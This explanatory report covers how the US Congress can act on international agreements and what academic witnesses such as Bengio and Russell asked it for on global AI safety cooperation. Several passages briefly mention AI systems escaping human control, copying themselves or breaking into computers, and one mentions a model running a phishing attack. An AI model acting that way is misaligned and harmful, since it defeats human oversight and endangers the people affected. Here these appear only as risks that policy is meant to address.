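# What the US Congress did with academic proposals for international cooperation on AI safety

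## How Congress can act on a proposal for international cooperation

Since 2023, university scientists have asked the United States Congress to support international cooperation on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). They are mainly concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and their successors. They have repeatedly asked for agreements between governments on how companies build and use these models, and for shared evaluation standards, which are common methods for countries to test models for dangerous abilities or failures. Some also want research laboratories that several countries oversee together, or a global oversight body. Advocates of such a body often compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear activities under agreements with states. The scientists made these requests as academic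 witnesses, giving Congress evidence at hearings, forums or briefings.

Congress has less power over international cooperation than over domestic policy, where it can write the rules itself. The president negotiates agreements with other countries. Congress can encourage, delay or approve an agreement, and it can provide or withhold funding.

### Hearings, forums and briefings

A hearing is the most formal way to give evidence to Congress. A committee calls witnesses, who submit written statements and answer questions, usually in public and often under oath. The published transcript preserves the exact wording of any proposal they make. Knowingly lying to the committee can be a crime even without an oath. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell gave evidence at a hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023. At a closed forum, legislators and their guests talk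 without press or public, and nobody takes an oath. Outsiders learn what was said only from statements that participants choose to release. Senator Chuck Schumer ran his AI Insight Forums for senators along these lines in late 2023. In a private briefing, a scientist talks to a few members or their staff, often with no public record, so the scientist's own account may be the only source for what was proposed.

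Congress is not obliged to act on an academic proposal. Each chamber makes decisions by voting on measures, and a witness cannot introduce one. Bills and resolutions come from members of the chamber, and treaties come from the president, according to *Bills, Resolutions, Nominations, and Treaties* (2025), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. An academic proposal therefore needs a legislator to sponsor it or a president to negotiate it before Congress can vote on it.

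### Treaties, executive agreements and political commitments

International lawyers call any binding agreement between states a treaty, but in US usage a treaty is an international agreement that the president may ratify only after two-thirds of the senators present consent. The president can make an executive agreement without that vote, and it also binds the country under international law. Treaties were the usual form in the early republic. Since the Second World War era, they have made up less than 7 percent of US international agreements, according to the scholarly count in the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023).

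A president's authority to make an executive agreement can come from Congress, an earlier treaty, or the president's own constitutional powers. Most often it comes from Congress, which either passes a law permitting agreements of that kind or approves a particular agreement afterwards. These are called congressional-executive agreements. In *International Law and Agreements*, Mulligan (2023) traces them back to 1792, when Congress let the postmaster general make arrangements with foreign post offices, and counts the North American Free Trade Agreement among the modern examples. An agreement that rests on the president's powers alone is legally weaker if Congress opposes it. Mulligan writes that it is uncertain whether the courts would give effect to such an agreement when the constitutional authority is unclear.

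The executive branch largely decides which form an international agreement takes. The State Department weighs eight factors, including Congress's preference. Scholars have argued for decades over whether some subjects require a treaty, and the courts have not settled the question.

Governments can also make non-binding instruments, or political commitments, which create no legal duty but give governments a moral and political incentive to comply. Presidents claim the power to make these without Congress, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the claim. AI testing institutes in two countries could probably use a non-binding document to align their methods under powers they already hold. But an international inspectorate with a right to enter American data centres would need binding obligations and very likely a change in domestic law, which only Congress can make.

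### What Congress can do, from consent to a letter

Consent to a treaty is the strongest step Congress can take. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the process starts when the president submits the text and the Senate refers it to its Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee can send the treaty back to the full Senate, with or without a recommendation, or take no action. Senators may then amend the text by simple majority, though the other parties would have to accept the change. They may also attach reservations, which limit the obligations the United States takes on, or understandings, which state how it interprets a clause. The Senate then votes on a resolution of ratification, which requires a two-thirds majority. The House has no vote. If the Senate consents, the president decides whether to ratify the treaty, and may do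 so only if he accepts the Senate's conditions.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in 2020 that the president alone has the power to withdraw from a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) notes that the courts have not gone that far and have tended to treat the matter as a political question. A treaty creating a verification regime, a system by which the parties check one another's compliance, could therefore take years to pass the Senate, and a later president could then end American participation alone.

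Congress can instead pass an ordinary law, which both chambers approve by majority and the president signs. Such a law can authorize an agreement in advance, approve a finished one, or do both. The CLOUD Act of 2018 gives advance permission for the executive to conclude data-sharing agreements, but only with countries that meet detailed requirements, including robust protection of privacy and civil liberties. An AI statute could in principle set similar conditions for sharing test results. Other laws require the executive to submit an agreement and wait while Congress considers it. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act required the executive to submit any agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, whether or not it was legally binding.

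Ordering the president to negotiate is harder. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that a law dictating the time, scope or objectives of negotiations can intrude on the president's powers, and one federal appeals court agreed when it refused to enforce a statute that told the secretary of state to negotiate a convention on sea turtles. Congress has continued to pass such orders. Presidents have signed some without complaint and said they would treat others as advice. When Congress approved a trade agreement with Taiwan in August 2023, it also required daily briefings during any future negotiations with Taiwan. President Biden signed the act but said he would treat such requirements as non-binding where they infringed on his power to negotiate. A bill saying that the president "shall" seek an AI agreement with China would meet the same objection, so whether it led to talks would still depend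 heavily on whether the president wanted them.

The next step down is authorization, a law that creates or continues a programme and permits spending on it. Congress could, for example, authorize the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, to work with its counterparts abroad. An office can often do such work without a law of its own, but a later administration can then close it more easily. An authorization doesn't provide money, which requires a separate law called an appropriation. A programme can be authorized but unfunded, or funded from a general budget line with no statute describing its purpose, so a claim that Congress "backed" a programme is unclear unless it specifies which kind of law Congress passed.

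Congress can also require reports and briefings. A reporting requirement forces officials to put a position in writing by a set date and gives committees something to question them about, though it does not change what the executive does abroad. Legislators often attach such requirements to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence law. Congress nearly always passes the NDAA, so legislators use it for measures that would struggle to pass alone. In late 2026, members of both parties were trying to add limits on AI chip exports to it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

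A simple resolution states the opinion of one chamber, and a concurrent resolution states the opinion of both. Neither has the force of law. Either kind of opinion can also appear in a bill as a "sense of Congress" clause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* (2016), foreign governments watch these statements of opinion closely for shifts in American policy, and non-binding resolutions helped to bring about the North Atlantic Treaty and the founding articles of the World Bank. Those resolutions passed, but one that a member has merely introduced expresses only the view of its sponsors.

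A letter is weaker still, because any member can sign one, no committee considers it, no chamber votes on it, and the recipient does not have to answer. The September 2026 letters on AI and China are examples. However, a letter is faster, and the signatures show who is prepared to support an idea in public.

### How Congress can obstruct

Congress's firmest means of stopping cooperation is its control over spending. It can decline to fund a programme or forbid an agency to spend money on a stated purpose. The best-known ban of this type is the Wolf Amendment, which Congress has included in spending laws since 2011. It bars NASA from using its funds for bilateral cooperation with China unless Congress specifically authorizes the work or NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the work poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology. A similar clause about AI testing could block joint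 work with Chinese institutes without any debate on a treaty.

Congress can also investigate, though this works more slowly. A committee chair can call officials to testify, demand documents and issue subpoenas without the president's approval. An agency whose foreign contacts draw such scrutiny may decide they are not worth the trouble.

Congress leaves most proposals unscheduled rather than banning or investigating them. The majority party decides which measures reach the floor (CBS News, *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber*, 2026), and a committee can hold a bill or a treaty indefinitely without voting against it. The public record often doesn't show whether a bill died in committee because it had determined opponents or because the chair was busy and the sponsor had other priorities.

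### The two-year limit

Each Congress lasts two years, and unfinished bills and resolutions lapse at its final adjournment. To revive one, a sponsor must reintroduce it under a new number and take it through committee again. The 118th Congress sat in 2023 and 2024, the 119th in 2025 and 2026, and the 120th opens on 3 January 2027. In late 2026, sponsors of unfinished AI bills were planning for the new Congress. One such bill was the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026 to impose safety duties on developers of frontier models. By November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him.

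If the Senate has not finished considering a treaty when a Congress ends, the treaty stays before the Senate in the next Congress. If the committee had already reported the treaty, it must do so again. A treaty can remain pending in this way for decades.

### The votes after November 2026

In the elections of 3 November 2026, the Democrats took nine Senate seats from the Republicans. KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026) reported that they will hold 56 seats to the Republicans' 44 in the new Congress, a count that became final with Alaska's result. The 56 include Angus King and Bernie Sanders, independents who side with the Democrats. As of 1 December, Lau and colleagues gave the Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three of the 435 undecided. The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) listed a recount in one Minnesota district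 and runoffs in two Louisiana districts on 12 December.

If the president negotiates an agreement on testing frontier models and submits it to the Senate as a treaty, two-thirds of the senators present must approve it. That means 67 votes if all 100 senators are present, or 60 if only 90 are. The Democrats have 56 seats, so with full attendance the treaty would need 11 Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it. In the outgoing Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats, it would have needed at least 14 votes from the Democratic side.

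Congress could instead put the same cooperation into an ordinary bill, which needs only a simple majority to pass. The Democrats have that majority, but senators can hold off the vote by prolonging debate (the filibuster). Ending debate normally takes 60 votes, so the bill needs 4 Republicans. Opponents can prolong debate on a treaty too, but a treaty with 67 supporters already has the 60. The political scientist Sarah Binder suggested in Stevenson (2026), *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, that winning 4 Republicans is harder than it sounds. Few senators sit near the ideological centre, and a bill changed enough to win four Republicans might win a dozen.

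The bill then goes to President Trump, who said before the election that he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, though he later spoke of working with the Democrats on health care. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The Democrats would then need 11 Republicans in the Senate and, if they finish with 259 House seats, 31 in the House. Philip Wallach, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Stevenson that such coalitions no longer looked inconceivable, particularly for proposals that return authority from the presidency to Congress. An AI law that lets Congress review whatever the president negotiates fits that description better than one that tells him to negotiate.

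The new majority can do some things without Republican votes. From January, its committee chairs can call academic witnesses, and the House can pass a simple resolution supporting international talks on AI. A similar resolution in the Senate could be filibustered, and would then need the same four Republican votes as a bill.

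## What the academic witnesses asked for

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held the first in a series of hearings on how to regulate AI. It heard two company executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM, and one academic, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Marcus first asked that independent scientists be able to examine AI systems before companies release them widely, in something like a clinical trial. "Ultimately, we may need something like CERN," he added, meaning a neutral international organization that would work on AI safety instead of high-energy physics. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that mostly European states jointly fund and run.

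Later in the hearing, Senator Richard Durbin asked which part of the US government could deal with the dangers the witnesses had described. Marcus said the country probably needed a cabinet-level organization for AI, and mentioned an essay in *The Economist* in which he had also suggested an international agency. Unlike a laboratory such as CERN, which does research and has no authority over outsiders, an agency would set or coordinate rules for companies and governments. Marcus did not tell Durbin whether he wanted both a laboratory and an agency, or one organization to do both jobs. Four weeks later, he answered senators' written questions in *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023). He listed eight measures, which did not include a laboratory. The third was "Working towards a global AI agency to coordinate international policy". The United States could take the other seven alone, including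 a national agency, licences for AI systems and a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs for medicines.

Marcus's main argument for global coordination at the hearing was about cost. If every country wrote its own rules, he said, a company might have to train about 190 versions of an expensive model, with a large climate impact, so the companies themselves would want common rules. This argument supports making national rules compatible, which governments could do by recognizing each other's approvals, without founding an agency. It also has little to do with the dangers Marcus had described in his opening statement. He told Durbin that the question of how an international agency would get its authority was "probably over my pay grade". He was firmer that the United States should lead the agency and that the whole world had to take part.

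Altman then asked to speak and backed Marcus. He compared the idea to the IAEA and admitted that it sounded impractical. He thought it could work because few companies make the chips that advanced models need and the US government has power over them, so the United States could set standards first and other countries would have to join in. Marcus later wrote that he was very surprised when Altman told him of his support just before the hearing, and that his 2017 proposal for a "CERN for AI" had met with little response. When Senator John Kennedy asked for two or three reforms at the May 2023 hearing, Marcus began with an FDA-style review and a nimble monitoring agency, not international cooperation, according to the forum post *Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI*.

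### The July hearing and four kinds of request

Ten weeks later the same subcommittee heard much more detailed proposals from two computer scientists. Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for helping develop deep learning, the method behind current AI models. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, had spent a decade working on how to keep control of machines more capable than people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified alongside them.

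Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, wrote that AI could match people at most mental tasks within a few years or a couple of decades. He worried most about the short end of that range, because he expected regulators and international organizations to need more than five years to prepare. He wanted them to prepare together because computer viruses and biological viruses cross borders, so a country with strict rules is still exposed to what someone builds under lax rules elsewhere.

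*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* discusses international matters only near the end, after long passages on how language models work and what American regulators should do. Russell repeated the core of those pages in a shorter text, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), for one of Senator Schumer's AI Insight Forums on 6 December 2023.

The requests of all three scientists fall into four kinds: agreements between governments, shared evaluation standards, joint research, and a global body.

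| Witness | Date | Request | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | 16 May 2023 | A neutral international organization for AI safety, like CERN | Joint research |
| Marcus | 16 May and 13 June 2023 | A global agency to coordinate AI policy | Global body |
| Bengio | 25 July 2023 | Minimum standards for all countries, which national regulators enforce | Shared evaluation standards |
| Bengio | 25 July 2023 | Non-profit laboratories in several countries under multilateral oversight | Joint research |
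| Bengio | 25 July 2023 | A worldwide treaty on AI safety | Agreement |
| Bengio | 25 July 2023 | A UN agency akin to the IAEA | Global body |
| Russell | 25 July 2023 | A ban on AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Agreement |
| Russell | 25 July and 6 December 2023 | An agreement to keep AI safe and under human control | Agreement |
| Russell | 25 July and 6 December 2023 | An international effort on AI safety research | Joint research |
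| Russell | 25 July and 6 December 2023 | An international coordinating body | Global body |

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, gave a closed briefing in September 2026. The briefing left no official transcript to compare with the 2023 testimony.

### Shared evaluation standards

Of the two academic witnesses in July, only Bengio asked for international standards for evaluating AI systems. He wanted independent auditors to assess the harm a system could do, under mandatory standards that would change as knowledge grows. Governments would restrict or ban systems with dangerous abilities, using criminal law if necessary. He wanted AI to face closer scrutiny than the drug, transport or nuclear industries do.

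Bengio devoted one sentence of his testimony to international cooperation. He proposed that governments agree on a minimum standard, which each national regulator would enforce on developers in its own country. "The pressure of commercial barriers" would push reluctant countries to comply. He did not specify the barriers. Complying countries might, for example, bar AI products from countries that ignored the standard, or refuse to sell chips to those countries.

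A scheme like this needs no world regulator. An American agency would inspect American companies under American law, which fits into the US system more easily than giving foreign inspectors a right of entry. But commercial barriers only hurt a country that depends on foreign customers or suppliers. A government with a large home market might accept the lost trade, and a secret military project has no customers to lose. Complying governments would also need a way to tell whether another country's regulator was really applying the standard.

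It was also unclear what the standard should contain. Bengio listed a dozen domestic measures that could contribute to it, such as requiring developers to document their safety analysis before training and before and after release, and to register any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He did not say which of these belonged in the global minimum. Russell conceded that nobody knew how to write a safety criterion that would exclude only those systems that threaten human survival, or how to define the earlier systems that might lead to them. An international standard has to specify what it forbids, so this problem affects any agreement as well as American law.

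Russell proposed getting around this by forbidding certain behaviour instead of certain systems. An AI system that copied itself or broke into other computers would have to come off the market at once. In his December statement he called such limits "red lines" and said developers should have to show regulators before release that a system would not cross them. He added that passing would not prove a system safe, but the rule would force companies to learn how to predict and control what they build. He proposed this as domestic regulation. The bans on self-copying and breaking into computers would suit an international standard well, since every government has reason to fear such behaviour and testers anywhere can look for it. His other examples, defaming real people and revealing classified information, would work poorly as international red lines because defamation law differs from country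 to country and few governments would help protect another's secrets.

The tests themselves were immature. Amodei told the senators that developers could not easily find all the bad behaviour a model was capable of without first releasing it to many users. His testimony is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), which has the same main title as the May transcript. He wanted a testing regime that could absorb new findings, as aviation rules did when engineers learned why planes crash. Bengio's word "evolving" suggests a similar view. The witnesses already expected that any fixed set of tests countries agreed on in 2023 would have to be replaced.

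Russell did ask for common standards on one other matter, the labelling of AI-generated text and images. He told the subcommittee that dozens of coalitions of media and technology organizations were each writing their own standards, and that bringing them together required national and "probably international" leadership. Such labels show where content came from, but not whether a model is dangerous.

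### Joint research

Bengio wanted two research programmes. One would be open to everyone and would study how to make AI safe and how to govern it. The other would be secret and would develop defences against an AI system that has escaped human control or that a criminal or hostile government has turned to harm. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that, by his own rough calculation, good regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of about 100. The remaining risk would come largely from people who ignore rules, so he thought societies also needed defences.

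A network of highly secure laboratories in several countries would do the countermeasures work. Bengio wanted the laboratories to be neutral and independent, ideally non-profit and outside government, with staff who understood both national security and AI. The participating governments would agree on the laboratories' mission, and auditors would check that the laboratories followed safety rules set by those governments and the wider international community. He told the senators that profit should play no part in the work because its only aim should be to defend humanity.

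Bengio gave the US senators two reasons for preferring many laboratories to one centre. First, nobody yet knew how to defend against an AI more capable than people, so he wanted several teams to try different ideas, which he thought a central laboratory would do less efficiently. Second, a country that hosted the only laboratory might stop being a democracy, which would leave an undemocratic government in sole control of an extremely powerful AI. Partners elsewhere with the same abilities could resist that government. He did not exempt any country from this worry, including the United States.

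Spreading the work across more laboratories also adds risks, which Bengio dealt with only briefly. Building defences against very capable AI may require very capable AI, and he warned that researchers could create the problem they were trying to solve. Each additional laboratory is another place where that could happen, or from which someone could steal a model. He proposed tight security and common oversight as protection. He also said that some of the findings would have to stay secret and go only to trusted parties. That is hard to reconcile with laboratories outside government, because scientists who handle classified material need a clearance that a government grants and can withdraw.

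Russell reported that some observers wanted an international research organization comparable to CERN, though he said it did not need a central facility. It could coordinate and fund research elsewhere, share the results and keep in touch with regulators. He thought every country could take part, because progress on AI safety benefits them all.

The two men probably differed on membership because they had different research in mind. Russell's list of topics includes AI systems that learn what people want, and mathematical methods for proving that a program will behave as intended. A country that shares such results with a rival loses little and may gain some safety. Bengio's countermeasures are more like military defences, in that publishing how they work can help an attacker get past them. He therefore wanted to build them with allies, and suggested starting with the G7 or the Five Eyes,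 the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

Speakers used "CERN" to describe different proposals. Marcus used the name for a neutral safety organization, and Russell used it for a research network without a central laboratory. Hodan Omaar, a think-tank analyst who gave a statement to one of the Senate forums, grouped a CERN for AI with an IAEA for AI as ways to coordinate policy or regulation.

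### Agreements between governments

Bengio asked for a worldwide treaty covering AI safety, AI governance and countermeasures. Because countries have very different cultures and norms, he proposed building on principles they had already accepted, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He also wanted common requirements on fairness. Such a treaty would be broad, and every added subject gives some government another reason to refuse. He seems to have seen this, since he argued that protection against rogue AI in particular justified aiming for worldwide agreement. He did not discuss whether the United States should join with the Senate's consent or by some other route.

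Russell argued that agreement should be possible because every state has an interest in AI that stays safe and under human control. He pointed to nuclear safety and to CFCs, the ozone-damaging gases that governments agreed to phase out. The CFC case partly supports him, because rival governments gave up a profitable technology whose damage would have reached all of them. But they knew which chemicals to ban, and industry could find substitutes. Russell himself wrote that nobody could yet define the dangerous class of AI systems. A government may also want AI to be safe and still believe that its own laboratories are careful enough.

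In his narrowest request, made in a footnote, Russell suggested banning AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. He saw an excellent chance for progress on arms control because the United States and China had both stated that AI should have no part in those decisions. The ban would forbid one use of AI, whatever the model, so diplomats would not have to agree on which models are too capable. Checking compliance would still be hard, because no nuclear power is likely to let a rival examine the software in its command system.

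Russell was also the only one of the three to set a deadline. He wanted governments to settle the form of a coordinating body and the outline of an agreement before an international meeting on AI proposed by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. Russell expected the meeting in December 2023, which gave governments less than five months. When he wrote to the Senate forum that December, the summit had already taken place at Bletchley Park. He cited a demonstration there in which a British official showed a language model running a phishing attack on a fictional Harvard student. He repeated that agreement should be possible but gave no new date.

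### A global body

All three scientists wanted a permanent international organization, but with different duties. Marcus's agency would coordinate policy. Bengio's UN agency would standardize the world's rules on who may have access to powerful systems, defences against cyberattack, safety limits, and fairness. He compared it to the IAEA, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites, but he left enforcement to national regulators and wrote nothing about a right for the agency to enter a data centre.

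Russell called an international coordinating body essential but left its design open, naming the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) as possible models. ICAO and the IMO adopt rules for air travel and shipping, which national authorities then apply to their own airlines and ships. Their approach is closer to what Bengio described than the IAEA's is. In the December statement, Russell kept the word "essential" but omitted the list of models.

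Russell argued for a new body partly because so many organizations were already involved. The United Nations, UNESCO, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI were all working on AI rules, he wrote, with little coordination between them. None had a clear mandate to reach an agreement that included all the major countries. Russell himself co-chaired an OECD expert group, sat on a UNESCO one, and represented the United States in a working group of the Global Partnership. Adding another organization could make coordination harder unless governments gave it the mandate that the others lacked.

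### Members, verification, cost and the part of Congress

Of the questions the witnesses left open, they said the most about which countries should take part. In his answers to questions from the Senate Judiciary Committee, Bengio proposed that every country follow some basic safety rules, perhaps through the UN, with China as the first country to approach, and that a smaller group of allies work on countermeasures. He did not explain who would decide which research belonged with which group. This matters because officials could disagree about whether a method for testing if a model can write a computer virus is safety research or sensitive defence work.

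Neither Bengio nor Russell described how countries would check on each other. Bengio's plan has auditors for developers and laboratories but none for national regulators. Russell proposed the nearest thing to a verification technology, but he meant it to stop criminals and other bad actors from running unsafe AI. Very few companies can make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars, and he suggested that computers should check each program before running it and refuse any they could not confirm as safe. At first the check might only look for the digital signature of an approved software maker. Later each program could carry a mathematical proof of safety, which the machine would test quickly.

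If governments agreed on what the chips should refuse, the same mechanism could help enforce an international agreement. Russell admitted that the change would take a huge effort from governments, industry and users. The stronger version also depends on proofs that don't exist for today's models, since by his own account nobody understands how those models work inside.

Bengio told the senators that the world should spend at least as much on protection as it was spending on making AI more capable, but he did not propose a budget. Russell's figures show how large that sum would be. In December he cited an estimate by Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's AI taskforce, that eight organizations seeking human-level AI had raised $20 billion in the first three months of 2023, or about $80 billion over a full year. At the July hearing Russell had put investment in such companies at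 roughly $10 billion a month, or $120 billion a year. He also told the senators that no government agency could match these amounts, and he preferred rules that would make the companies spend their own money on safety. He argued that if regulators could pull a faulty product until its maker proved the fault would not recur, a company that did not understand its own systems could go out of business. None of the witnesses proposed how much the United States should pay toward an international laboratory or agency.

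Near the end of the July hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked Russell and Bengio each for one or two things Congress should do right away. Russell asked for a US regulatory agency and a rule removing AI systems from the market if they behaved unacceptably. Bengio agreed and also asked for heavy investment in safety, through incentives for companies and direct funding for non-profit organizations. Such funding could have supported an American member of his laboratory network, but he did not say so. Neither scientist mentioned a treaty or a UN agency in his answer.

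Russell and Bengio both linked a domestic agency to cooperation abroad. Russell wrote that the United States would find it hard to take part in global coordination if it split responsibility for AI among several agencies and committees. Bengio said in his closing remarks that the country needed a single voice to coordinate with others. He also admired a Canadian bill that set broad objectives and left the details to regulators, who could revise them quickly. An American agency with similar powers could adopt each new version of an international standard without another vote in Congress. Russell warned against writing everything into the statute, citing the European Union, whose legislators had to add a section on large language models to their AI Act because nobody had been thinking about such models when the drafting began.

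## The proposal for a global oversight body

The academic witnesses' most ambitious request was for a permanent international organization. Several senators were interested in it at the two 2023 hearings, but they usually ended up discussing an American agency instead. That September, the subcommittee's two leaders published an outline for an AI law that included the American agency but not the international organization.

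### The first answers, in May 2023

Thirteen senators questioned Marcus, Altman and Montgomery on 16 May. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, published a rush transcription of the hearing that day, and its wording may differ slightly from the official record. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, spoke first after Marcus asked for a body like CERN. He mentioned genetics research as a field where worry about a new technology had led countries to cooperate. He then asked whether independent laboratories should publish scorecards on AI models and did not return to the CERN proposal.

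Durbin thought about the problem more than most of his colleagues did. When Marcus brought up an international agency, Durbin replied that he had wanted to turn to that next. He hoped Congress would create a great American agency, he said, but it would have no control over "what's going to bombard us from outside the United States". He asked how an international authority could get the power to regulate everyone fairly. He also distinguished AI from nuclear technology, because the US government had been involved in nuclear work from the first day, while AI was an innovation without a boundary. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants an IAEA for AI, because Washington already controlled its nuclear secrets when it offered to share some of them, but it would first have to get control of what AI companies know.

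Altman's answer about chips and American power over the companies partly addressed this point. Blumenthal then said that Europe was already writing AI rules and that the United States needed to be in the lead, which did not address Durbin's question about how countries could share authority.

Senator Christopher Coons asked Marcus which international body could best bring governments together. Coons suggested learning from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, because it had given countries a common account of the problem even where they disagreed about what to do. Marcus thought the UN, UNESCO and the OECD should all be involved, but said he was not qualified to choose the model. Coons concluded that the United States should work at both the national and the international level, and announced hearings on AI, patents and copyright.

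A panel like the IPCC, which reviews research and writes reports but has no authority over companies, would have far less power than the agencies Marcus and Bengio wanted. Coons also wanted the international body to "reflect our values", which is hard to combine with worldwide membership because the body becomes less likely to reflect any one government's values as more governments join.

Senator Lindsey Graham also used a nuclear comparison, but his was to a US agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has to license nuclear power plants. He wanted an agency that could grant AI licences and take them away. He referred in passing to "this world organization that doesn't exist, maybe it will", and said that nobody would get the matter right without dealing with China. Altman, who had brought up the IAEA, then said he would accept something less than a world organization, as long as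 some set of standards or controls had effect everywhere.

Senator Peter Welch was the most open about preferring an American body. He told Altman that he would be "much more confident if we had our agency" than if the country entered international discussions. He thought it would work better to start with rules that suited the United States. Altman thought the country could do both. The year before, Welch had introduced a bill for a federal digital commission in the House, and Senator Michael Bennet had introduced it in the Senate. Welch planned to reintroduce it. Nobody at the hearing mentioned a bill for an international agency.

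Senator Cory Booker told Marcus that there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle globally" and asked for advice on forming an agency. Marcus recommended holding international meetings very soon with people who knew how agencies had grown in the past. Booker then asked Altman about OpenAI's unusual structure. Near the end of the hearing, Booker dismissed a six-month pause in AI development, partly because no body existed that could enforce one, which an advocate of a global agency would take as a reason to create such a body.

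Senator Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, distrusted agencies because, in his experience, the industries they were supposed to watch usually ended up controlling them. He preferred to let injured people sue AI companies. He did not discuss an international agency, though his objection would apply to one. The other six senators did not mention one either, and asked about subjects such as copyright, elections, languages other than English and child safety. When Senator Kennedy asked for two or three reforms, Altman, like Marcus, proposed only measures the United States could take alone: a licensing agency, safety standards and independent audits.

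A summary by the law firm Pillsbury lists Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency. All four had also responded in some way to the idea of acting globally, so the senators who engaged with a world body were largely the ones who wanted an American regulator. They disagreed about whether an American regulator would be enough. Welch seemed to think it might be, at least at first, while Durbin clearly did not.

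### July 2023

Only five senators attended the hearing with Bengio and Russell ten weeks later. By then Blumenthal had decided that the country needed a regulator that would also fund research into defences against AI systems that escape control. He opened by listing rules he thought were gaining support in both parties. They included licences for high-risk development, testing by outsiders or, preferably, the new agency, limits on the use of AI in elections and nuclear warfare, and openness about how models work. The list did not include an international institution. In his opening statement, Russell said he supported the ideas the committee had been discussing, and named an international coordinating body as one of them.

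Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, raised the subject himself in the second hour. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he asked which countries were closest to the United States in AI, and whether there were rogue nations that it needed to bring into "some international body of cooperation". Russell answered the first part at length, comparing Britain, China, France and Russia. He said nothing about an international body, although he had called one essential in his written testimony.

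Bengio recommended research with allies, and Blumenthal prompted him to bring up his network of laboratories. Blumenthal then said that "our national oversight body", which would license and register AI developers, could presumably still cooperate with other countries. He guessed that this was one reason to have a single agency. Bengio agreed and then raised his proposal for worldwide safety rules, perhaps through the UN. Blumenthal called these observations "extremely timely and important" but then asked about a way to shut down dangerous AI systems, and the UN did not come up again.

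Blumenthal's choice to put a domestic regulator first was not a simple rejection of Bengio's plan, which relied on national regulators and could reasonably begin with an American one. But the international part then had to wait for an agency that Congress had yet to create, and nobody at the hearing proposed a date or procedure for returning to it.

The other senators showed less interest. Senator Amy Klobuchar wanted "an American way of putting things in place" so that the country did not simply defer to the rest of the world. Hawley's questions on national security were mostly about the supply of chips. Blumenthal closed by saying the hearing's purpose was to develop an agile and fast body, which he presented as a job for the federal government.

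### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework for an AI law in early September 2023, about six weeks after the July hearing. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and security, lists its five pillars. The first is to "Establish a Licensing Regime Administered by an Independent Oversight Body". This body would be the American agency that both men had discussed with the witnesses, and none of the five pillars would create an international organization.

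The framework would require companies to register with the oversight body if they developed sophisticated AI models or models for high-risk situations, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). The framework addresses other countries in its third pillar, "Defend National Security and International Competition", which would use export controls, sanctions and other legal restrictions to limit the transfer of AI technology to adversary nations.

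The third pillar contains only restrictions of this kind, though they do not rule out cooperation. The United States guarded its nuclear technology closely throughout the Cold War, yet both it and the Soviet Union belonged to the IAEA. A government can refuse to sell a rival its best chips and still agree with that rival on what AI systems must never do.

Much of the framework resembles what the academic witnesses had asked for within the United States. Marcus and Bengio both wanted licences and wanted people outside the companies to examine AI systems. The senators did not necessarily take these ideas from them, because Blumenthal had read out a very similar list before Bengio and Russell spoke in July, and similar proposals were reaching Congress from elsewhere. In June, CSET's executive director had told the House Science Committee that the country might need a new agency or organization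 to check how AI was used and to license AI software.

The framework also includes the private lawsuits Hawley preferred. Its second pillar is "Ensure Legal Accountability for Harms", which, according to Akin Gump's summary, includes a right for private individuals to sue. Blumenthal had argued in July that such lawsuits were a good check on agencies that fall under the influence of the companies they regulate, which was what Hawley feared. The framework includes the regulator Blumenthal wanted as well. Neither senator had insisted on an international body.

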